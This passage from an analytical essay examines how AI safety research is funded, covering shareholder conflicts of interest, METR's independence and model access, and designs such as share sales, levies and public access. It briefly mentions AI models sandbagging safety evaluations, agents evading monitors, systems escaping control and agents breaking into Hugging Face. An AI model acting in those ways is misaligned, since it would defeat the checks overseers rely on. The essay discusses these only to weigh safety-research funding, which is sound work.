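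The table applies the same 0.1 per cent fall to the larger holdings. It values Anthropic shares at $83, except those in the Moskovitz–Tuna holding, for which it uses the May valuation.

| Holding | Size | Approximate value | Loss from a 0.1 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion in October 2025 | $130 million |
| Anthropic founders' pledged shares | 80% of about 1.68 billion shares | $112 billion | $112 million |
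| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $71 billion | $71 million |
| Shares reserved to match employees' gifts | More than 550 million shares | $46 billion | $46 million |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable holding | Up to 0.8% of Anthropic | Up to $7.7 billion | Up to $7.7 million |

The Moskovitz–Tuna holding is the smallest of the five, but Coefficient Giving already funds a large part of the field. The founders have mostly not yet decided where their money will go.

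### Public money and the Alignment Project

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so their budgets do not rise and fall with a developer's share price. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created the Alignment Project to fund independent research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project's grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover subjects including economics, game theory and cryptography. Researchers may also get computing power and expert advice.

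OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, which brought the total to more than £27 million, according to Business Today. OpenAI thus provided about a fifth of the money. It said that its contribution would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects and would only increase the number funded. It also argued that outside researchers were valuable because they could pursue ideas that did not fit any one company's plans.

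This promise comes from the company that gave the money, as the tobacco industry's promise of scientific freedom did. But a government institute runs the selection process, which existed before OpenAI contributed. Other funders also provide about four-fifths of the money, so the project could continue on a smaller scale if OpenAI disliked the results and gave nothing more. OpenAI's promise covers the selection of projects, but researchers who later want special access to its models may still have to ask the company.

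The Alignment Project's whole fund is tiny compared with what developers spend. Anthropic's purchases and leases due within 12 months average about $8 million an hour, so the fund would cover a little over four hours of them. Small grants can still be useful for research that needs very little computing power, such as a mathematician's work on a proof. But none of these grants could pay for an experiment that requires training a frontier model, and only a developer can decide to run one.

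### What there is to own in AI safety research

Patents have mattered little so far in AI safety research, because much of it produces papers and code that anyone can read. There is also usually no product to pay a royalty on, since developers are the main users of many safety methods and can often write their own version.

Suppose a doctoral student develops a test that detects when an AI model is deliberately performing badly in a safety evaluation. The student publishes the method, and every developer can use it. If someone employed by an AI developer invents the same test, the company owns the code under a typical employment contract and can decide whether to publish the method. More importantly, if the company's own model fails the test, it can keep that result secret.

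The company doesn't need a patent for this, because it can treat the result as a trade secret. An outsider with the published method may be able to repeat the test on a model the company sells, but not on one it hasn't released. Some tests also require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which developers of commercial models rarely share.

Access to technology can be so valuable that investors bargain for it. Fortune (2025) reported that in OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft kept a stake worth about $135 billion and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Microsoft can gain from a useful safety method by building it into its own products, even if nobody patents the method or pays a royalty.

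Outside researchers who are given access usually have to keep what they learn confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the evaluator sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The policy covers information about unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company would not let outsiders examine an unreleased model if they might leak its details. But it means that readers of a published evaluation cannot see everything the evaluators saw.

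A grant agreement can require researchers to publish their code and data, or leave the decision to them and their employers. Publication probably matters more to other safety researchers than patent ownership. A funder with shares in one developer would have a financial reason to let that developer use a new method first, even though publishing it immediately would make more models safer.

### METR's money and its free tokens

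METR is a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

This rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under the earlier rule, Anthropic's growing value could have made METR dependent on the company's shareholders.

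METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* argues that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. The article doubles this to get $142 million a year, but donors may have promised the money for several years, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

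The social media post behind the Protos article claimed that the Moskovitz–Tuna shares support METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify the claim. Neither organisation appears on METR's current list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. According to itbb, Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022.

Money from an Anthropic investor is easier to trace. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, including $428,000 in matching money. METR's rule does not exclude investors. It also does not clearly cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund that later chooses METR, because the employee would not have directed the money there. The Tallinn grant was less than 1 per cent of the $71 million that METR later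 announced, so losing a similar grant would do METR little harm.

Free use of developers' models may matter more. Developers sell access to their models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens worth $3 million a year would help an evaluator as much as a $3 million annual grant to buy them. The evaluator could perhaps replace that subsidy by raising more from donors, but donors can't buy it access to an unreleased model that the developer refuses to share.

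METR's policy separates its assessments from developers' money, but METR still depends on their cooperation. Fear of losing access could influence which projects an evaluator chooses, as it may for academics who rely on social media companies' data. Evaluators could also influence developers, because a developer that cut off a respected evaluator after a critical report would look as though it had something to hide.

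### Who pays for an evaluator inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give outside "embedded evaluators" access similar to an employee's so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Protos reports that Anthropic then announced an eight-week agreement giving METR access to employees and internal transcripts.

METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company. If it applies the same policy inside Anthropic, its donors will pay its staff, while Anthropic provides access and perhaps more free tokens. Donors would then be subsidising a check on a company worth more than $1 trillion, which is odd, but METR would not become a supplier to the company it is assessing.

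The cost could become a problem if the practice spread. Keeping a team of the same size in one company all year would take 6.5 times as much work as an eight-week visit, and more than 32 times as much at five companies. Donors might not want to pay for that indefinitely, especially if many of the richest potential donors work for frontier developers and METR has to turn them away.

Other evaluators already charge developers. Irregular, a security company, sells them tests and audits. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its authors work at Irregular and that two of them co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the paper's priorities, which include standards for testing AI security and protocols for auditing AI companies. Irregular's researchers helped design the study's interviews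 and workshop, and the company could sell more of its services if people followed the recommendations.

RAND, the research organisation that worked on the paper with Irregular, gave the full disclosure to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the outcome. It asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the conflicted authors and judge whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a much stronger safeguard than disclosure alone, because the reviewers had to examine whether the interest had affected the work.

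A similar review could check an embedded evaluator's public report, but the reviewers would need access to some of the same confidential material. They could not easily detect questions the evaluator chose not to ask. A company that pays its evaluator can also choose a different one next year. Under METR's arrangement, a company cannot withhold a fee, but it can still choose not to invite METR back after the eight weeks.

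## Ways to separate funding from ownership in AI safety research

Anthropic does not pay METR, but it can decide whether to give METR access again after the eight weeks. Separating funding from ownership in AI safety therefore has to address share prices and access to models much more than patents.

Suppose a foundation owns $2 billion of shares in one frontier developer and has $5 million to spend on safety. It could pay for a tool that developers would buy to stop AI agents from doing things their users have forbidden. Or it could pay for a study of whether a model already on sale can get round such tools, which might show that the model is unsafe. The foundation's advisers expect the tool to prevent $20 million of harm. They give the study a one-in-four chance of finding a serious fault and think correcting it would prevent $100 million of harm, so the study would prevent $25 million of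 harm on average.

The foundation would be better off financially with the tool. The tool would bring in $1 million in licence fees and make the developer's products easier to sell, raising the share price by 0.1 per cent and adding $2 million to the foundation's holding. A serious fault would lower the share price by 1 per cent and cost the foundation $20 million, which gives an expected loss of $5 million. If the foundation values a dollar of its own money at 90 cents of public benefit (θ = 0.9 in the earlier formula), the tool scores 22.7 and the study 20.5. The foundation chooses the tool, although the study is worth more to the public and nobody at the foundation would gain personally from either.

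### How AI safety differs from medicine

A shareholder in an AI developer has a financial interest in almost any study of that developer's models, whereas a charity with a royalty on a cancer drug has little at stake in a study of somebody else's asthma inhaler. In the example, the shares account for $7 million of the $8 million difference between the tool and the study in the foundation's accounts, and the licence fees account for the other $1 million.

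Researchers who doubt an approved drug can usually buy it, and the pills stay the same during the trial. But an AI developer can change its model overnight, close a researcher's account, and keep the model's weights and usage records to itself. "Unsafe" is also harder to define for an AI model than for a drug. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told NDTV Profit that medical researchers test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. She wants AI safety tests to reflect the different ways people use the models.

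AI safety researchers also have few funders to turn to after a refusal, whereas a medical researcher whose study one charity rejects can often try a government agency or several other charities. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

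Safety research can make AI more capable. For example, a program that recognises an agent's mistakes can also help train a better agent. Giving away every result is therefore riskier than giving away maps of the human genome was.

### Five designs

| Design | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | The funder's shares | A fixed schedule or independent trustees, with an outside panel making sensitive grants meanwhile | Cash or a broad portfolio |
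| Common owner | Safety patents, software and test data | A board with no ties to developers | Free licences |
| Pool | A levy on developers, or payments under contract | An independent panel | Grants |
| Open grants | Grant money with conditions attached | The funder chooses projects, and an independent reviewer can delay hazardous details | Published results and open licences |
| Public access | Public money, computing power and a right to use models | A public body | Access for approved researchers |

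Parts of these designs appear in proposals by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and by critics of technology companies. The rest adapts the precedents from medicine and charity to AI safety. The numbers, deadlines and combinations of rules are illustrative and do not come from any organisation's published plan.

### Selling the shares

The foundation announces that it will sell an eighth of its shares every three months for two years. After two sales, the tool still scores higher than the study, by 22.3 to 21.6. After three, the study is slightly ahead, and when all the shares are sold it leads by 25 to 20.9. The foundation's choice changes before it has sold everything, but it cannot know in advance how much it needs to sell, because it can only guess the real values.

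Anthropic already makes most of its employees schedule their share sales in advance. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they can sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. For later sales, they must agree in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. American rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. These plans are meant to prevent insider trading, and a similar plan would stop a foundation from rushing to sell its shares just before a grantee published bad news.

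However, the foundation's plan for selling its shares should not include a price condition. If the plan allowed sales only at $80 or more, a study that pushed the price down to $79 would stop the sales, which would give the foundation an extra reason to avoid the study. Selling a fixed number of shares at the market price on set dates removes that extra reason, though the foundation would still prefer a high price on each date.

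Until the foundation has sold all its shares in the developer, its managers should recuse themselves from grants that could affect the developer and leave those decisions to an outside panel. The panel needs its whole budget in cash at the start. Otherwise a fall in the share price would reduce what it could spend, and it would have the same financial interest in the developer as the managers.

Independent trustees could manage the sale instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial model. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they elect directors rather than manage a charity's investments. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that they choose their successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. The independent trustees would need instructions to sell the foundation's shares. If they only held the shares, very little would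 change, because the foundation would know what it had given them and would still receive the income.

This design fails if new shares keep arriving. Anthropic's employees donate shares, and the company matches their gifts with more shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A foundation that finished selling in 2028 might by then have received a new block of shares from another donor. It could refuse gifts of shares in companies it studies, or add each gift to its sale schedule as soon as it arrived.

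The market may also limit how quickly a large holder can sell its shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a timetable that releases insiders' shares in stages, sometimes hundreds of millions at once, until after the second-quarter 2027 results. Anthropic's prospectus warns that these sales, or even the expectation of them, could lower the price. A foundation selling at the same time could get less than it hoped for.

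### A common owner for patents, software and data

In the second design, the foundation gives the tool to a separate body that licenses it free to every developer. Researchers elsewhere could also assign their patents, programs and test data to this body. It resembles the trust that the Structural Genomics Consortium uses to keep its materials free of patents, but it would mostly own software.

Common ownership would be particularly useful for test data. If a developer trains its model on the questions in a safety test, the model may pass without being any safer. A common owner could keep some questions secret, run the test itself and publish the scores. No developer could buy the questions, and no funder would earn more when a particular company passed.

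However, the design doesn't change the foundation's choice between the tool and the study. Without the licence fees, the tool's score falls from 22.7 to 21.8, still above the study's 20.5. The foundation has given up ownership of the research but kept its shares, which matter more to the choice.

The body would also need money to keep the tool updated, because a tool that works on today's agents may fail on next year's. If updates cost $1 million a year and licences are free, the body must find a donor, and the obvious candidates are the companies that use the tool. The board could then find it awkward to publish a low score for one of them. Charging every developer the same published rate to cover the cost of updates would be safer than asking for donations.

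Sampura Research, a new non-profit founded by former Google employees, is working on something close to the tool in the example. NDTV Profit reports that it has raised $6.5 million, including money from Coefficient Giving, and has promises of another $4.2 million. It plans to build a "judge" that combines human reviewers with an AI system to help companies find weaknesses that their models could exploit. It also plans a public leaderboard comparing this judge with ones that use AI alone. An independent owner could run such a leaderboard with less suspicion of favouring Sampura's judge.

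Free licensing becomes a problem if the tool makes models more capable. The board could withhold a dangerous program or license it only to developers that accept certain security rules. The board would then decide which companies gain an advantage, and companies would have a strong reason to influence its members.

### A pool that developers pay into

A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would cost Anthropic about $68 million a year at its current rate of sales. Anthropic's share alone would pay for 13 projects of $5 million each. Developers could instead sign contracts to pay into a pool for several years. This would not need a new law, but a company could leave when its contract expired.

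A panel whose members owned no shares in developers would choose the study over the tool, by 25 to 20. It could protect itself with two rules from the Health Effects Institute. Nobody who works for a developer would vote on grants, and a different committee would review the finished research. If the panel published the proposals it rejected, outsiders could see whether it was avoiding studies of its largest contributors.

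The levy still gives the pool a small financial interest in Anthropic's sales. If the study reduced those sales by 1 per cent, the pool would lose $680,000 a year. That is much less than the study's $25 million value to the public, but several such findings could cost the pool enough to fund one or two grants. Fixing the payments in advance for five years would postpone the loss until the payments were next set.

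Finding independent panel members may be harder than collecting the money, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one and still own its shares, or hope to work for one soon. The pool could recruit members from computer security, statistics and medicine, and pay advisers without a vote for technical advice. This panel might miss a good idea that an insider would recognise, but it would probably ask for more evidence about harm to ordinary users, a subject on which AI companies have published little.

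OpenAI's gift to the British government's Alignment Project is the nearest existing example of payment by contract. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is much larger, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic's board decides whether to add to the fund's shares as Anthropic grows, so it is not a pool in this sense. In October, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that AI companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries of their giving.

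If Anthropic transferred 1 per cent of the fund to an independent pool, the pool would receive about $710 million. The pool should ask for cash, because a panel that held $710 million in Anthropic shares would lose $7.1 million, more than the study cost, if the study lowered the share price by 1 per cent.

### Grants that guarantee publication

Under the fourth design, the grant agreement requires researchers to publish their results and release their code and data under an open licence. The foundation lists the study publicly when it awards the grant, so that people notice if no result appears. If the researchers find a serious fault, they tell the developer at once and, after 90 days, publish what the fault is and how much harm it could do. An independent reviewer can hold back details that would help an attacker for up to a year, but the researchers must say that they have withheld something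 and when they expect to release it.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues for keeping some of this research secret for longer, because criminals or an AI system that has escaped control could use published defences to design attacks that avoid them. He also wants researchers not to share any discovery that makes AI more capable. Publishing such methods may be unsafe even after a long delay.

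The objection is stronger for the tool than for the study. Publishing exactly how a monitor works could help an agent evade it, whereas users need to know when a model already on sale is unsafe. A reviewer could treat the two differently and let trusted laboratories share a defence without making it public. But a developer could abuse any exception for hazardous results by calling an embarrassing result hazardous, so neither the developer nor its shareholders should appoint the reviewer.

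How well publication rules work also depends on what happens before anyone writes the paper. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the results show. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a company that controls the data could check the results privately before deciding whether to offer academics a collaboration. In the joint research on the 2020 election, the researchers registered their plans in advance, but Meta secretly introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content while the researchers were measuring its effects. An AI developer could similarly make a model more cautious for the duration of a study.

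Guaranteed publication also does not help the study get funded. The foundation still chooses the projects and still loses money if the study finds a fault. It may become less willing to pay for the study because it can no longer keep bad results quiet. The guarantee works best for a funder that has already sold its shares.

### Public access to models and computing power

The example has assumed that the researchers can examine the model properly. Suppose the developer lets them use only the public version, and their chance of finding the fault falls from one in four to one in ten. The study is then worth $10 million on average, half as much as the tool, so even a funder with no shares or licence fees would choose the tool. A developer can therefore change which research is worth funding by restricting access, without giving anyone a financial interest.

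The fifth design gives a public body the power to require developers to give researchers access to their models. Researchers would submit a plan to the body, which would check their qualifications and security, as it might for people who want to use confidential medical records. Approved researchers could examine the model and records of how people use it in a secure facility, with enough publicly funded computing power to run their tests. The developer could point out security risks but could not reject a study because it expected to dislike the result.

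Social media research can go wrong even when companies agree to share data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Social Science One, a programme in which researchers waited almost two years for data from Meta. After producing several papers, the researchers discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta did this deliberately, but the researchers had no other data to check it against. Meta is now giving four laboratories data for a project on teenagers, but won't let them request the specific content the teenagers saw. The person appointed to oversee Meta's collaboration on the 2020 election described that collaboration as "independence by permission".

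A legal right of access would need ways to detect such problems. Researchers could send the same requests to the model in the secure facility and to the version that customers use, and compare the answers. They could also ask for a sample of usage records and check it against records that people had agreed to share. Penalties for late or incomplete data would help. Europe has begun to give researchers legal rights to social media data under its Digital Services Act, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues think other governments should follow.

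Public access would be less useful for the tool, because developers that want to buy it already have a reason to let its makers test it. Public access therefore complements private money well. But a government that uses a company's models in its army, or wants the company to beat foreign rivals, may not want anyone to find that the models are unsafe. Storing a model's weights in more places also gives thieves more targets. A body with its own appointed board and several years of guaranteed funding would be harder for ministers to influence than an office inside a department, but it would still depend on the legislature.

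### Bengio's non-profit laboratories

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for his work on the methods behind modern AI. In 2023 he proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories, funded mostly by governments, to develop defences against AI systems that escape human control. The laboratories would be in several democracies and share their progress. An international body would coordinate them, set their rules and perhaps pool their computing power.

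Bengio argues for the non-profit form mainly because a company would face conflicts of interest. Investors expect growing revenue, so a company will want to dominate its market and keep its discoveries from competitors. His example is an AI system that cannot act on its own, which would be safer than an agent but have fewer commercial uses. He concedes that a company could probably raise money faster and from more sources.

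He thinks government money carries risks too. A government might want to use the research for military or economic advantage, or against its political opponents at home, so he wants several democracies to negotiate the terms together. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) makes a broader case for managing the most powerful AI as a global public good.

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montréal that says it puts safety before "commercial imperatives" (LawZero, 2025). It is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no goals of its own. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), the system would estimate the probability that another AI agent's action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This is the same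 kind of tool as the one in the example, but LawZero has no shareholders who would profit from selling it.

LawZero started with 15 staff and nearly $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* lists Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among its supporters. Although LawZero is a non-profit, it still relied on the field's few large donors, including Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

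In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. LawZero (2026) said it would use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing facility in Canada. The money makes LawZero much less dependent on individual donors. Support from two governments is also a first step towards the international funding that Bengio wanted.

But both governments hope for a national advantage. Canada's AI minister said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms", and Germany's digital minister spoke of strengthening technological sovereignty. Bengio warned about economic interests like these in 2023. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. A minister can't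 own shares in a non-profit, but could still decline to renew LawZero's grant.

LawZero can study its own models without permission, but it would need a developer's cooperation, or a law, to examine the inside of a model the developer sells. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urges researchers to join groups such as his, though he acknowledges that people inside the companies have "vastly more information and resources". He says LawZero has a plan to raise billions more.

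### The case for commercial safety companies

Some people think AI safety research should rely more on profit and less on grants. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that companies mostly improve safety when lawsuits, fines or nervous investors make unsafe products expensive. If so, a business that sells safety may achieve more than a charity that urges companies to be safer. The essay uses computer security as its model, because the rising cost of attacks created a large industry there.

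*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* also points out that non-profits are fragile because they rely on a few grantmakers. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, then collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it. A company with hundreds of customers can survive losing one. Its founders can also put their profits into more safety work.

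Customers provide information as well as money. The essay quotes Dave Orr, who says that non-profits easily end up doing work that sounds good to funders but has no effect, while a business soon learns whether anyone wants its product. A company whose tool monitors thousands of agents would also see failures that a laboratory might never think to test for. The foundation could wait years to learn as much from its grant.

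Investors have far more to spend than charities do. *The Economist* counted 29 new independent AI laboratories that had raised a total of $23 billion in two years (cited in Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe AI system more intelligent than people, raised $8 billion of this, nearly 40 times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

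These figures support the argument less than they seem to. Fewer than 35 per cent of the laboratories had released anything commercial, so most were spending investors' money without pressure from customers. Only some of the laboratories focus on safety. Safe Superintelligence also intends to make AI more capable, so much of its money may pay for the kind of system that other safety researchers worry about.

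Kat Woods, also quoted in the essay, argues that businesses distort incentives more than non-profits do, because most customers care about their own immediate needs rather than improving the world. Marius Hobbhahn worries that founders can easily justify each small departure from their mission until it is hard to turn back. Critics of commercial safety work often cite OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. According to the essay, OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement by 2024, and about half of its safety researchers left that year.

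The essay responds that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards at the US government's request even though a $200 million contract was at risk. A company can profit from being trustworthy, but customers can reward a safe model only if they can tell it from an unsafe one. The study is meant to determine which models are safe.

Commercial funding suits a tool that prevents accidents much better than a study that might show a product is unsafe. A developer will pay for the tool because accidents are expensive, but it has little reason to pay for proof that its own product is unsafe and let someone else publish it. An insurer or a large customer might pay for the study, but might also keep the result private. Anthropic makes a related distinction when it says it keeps its safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

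This affects how the foundation should spend its $5 million. If there is an even chance that a company would build the tool anyway, a grant for it is worth $10 million to the public instead of $20 million. The stronger the case for commercial safety companies, the more reason charities have to fund studies that companies won't buy.

Some tools still need grants. Rishub Jain, who founded Sampura, previously worked at Google DeepMind on combining human and AI oversight. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that the combination was only modestly better than AI alone. NDTV Profit reports that his colleagues lost interest and he left the team. He later asked Coefficient Giving for a small research grant, and it encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. Developers might buy his tool once it works, but they may not fund the research needed to find out whether it works.

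### The case for keeping the shares

A foundation that sells its shares gives up any later increase in their value. If it sells $2 billion of shares and spends 5 per cent of the proceeds each year, it can make $100 million in annual grants. If it keeps the shares and the developer doubles in value, the same rate of spending could provide $200 million a year. AsiaOne cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to planned giving. Forcing donors to sell early could reduce that sum.

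Separating funding from ownership could also protect the funding. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.91 the next, according to Zinner. A holding worth $2 billion at the opening would have lost about $405 million in two days, enough for 81 grants of $5 million. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a more extreme example of the risk to grantees when a funder keeps most of its money in one company.

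A better argument for keeping some exposure to AI is that selling all its AI shares would leave the foundation relatively poor in the circumstances it worries about most. If AI advances quickly, safety research will probably become more urgent, and AI shares will probably rise. The foundation will have less money if AI disappoints, but it will also need less.

The foundation can get much of this benefit without owning $2 billion of one company by moving the money into a fund that invests in many AI companies and chipmakers. If 5 per cent of its money were in the developer that the study would examine, a 1 per cent fall in that developer's shares would cost the foundation $1 million instead of $20 million. The study would score 24.8 and the tool 21.0. A finding that frightened investors away from the whole industry would still be expensive, so the fund would not remove the conflict from every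 study.

Shareholders may also be able to influence a company from within. Dustin Moskovitz told *The New York Times* in a statement that he and Cari Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety". He also served as a board observer, who can attend meetings but cannot vote. Despite his investment, he has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic and AI are advancing too quickly for society to control, according to the newspaper, as quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

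But ordinary shareholders have little formal power there because the founders and the trust together control most of the votes. A small shareholder might get a conversation with the company but could not stop it from releasing a model.

Two foundations could avoid the conflict without selling any shares. If one owned AI shares and the other did not, the first could pay for malaria nets and leave AI safety to the second. Each could still spend as much as before, and the people deciding whether to look for problems with a model would lose no money if any were found. The foundations would have to be separate organisations with separate budgets. If Coefficient Giving, which funds both global health and AI safety, merely assigned the money from AI shares to its health programme, a fall in the share price would still leave it with less to spend overall.
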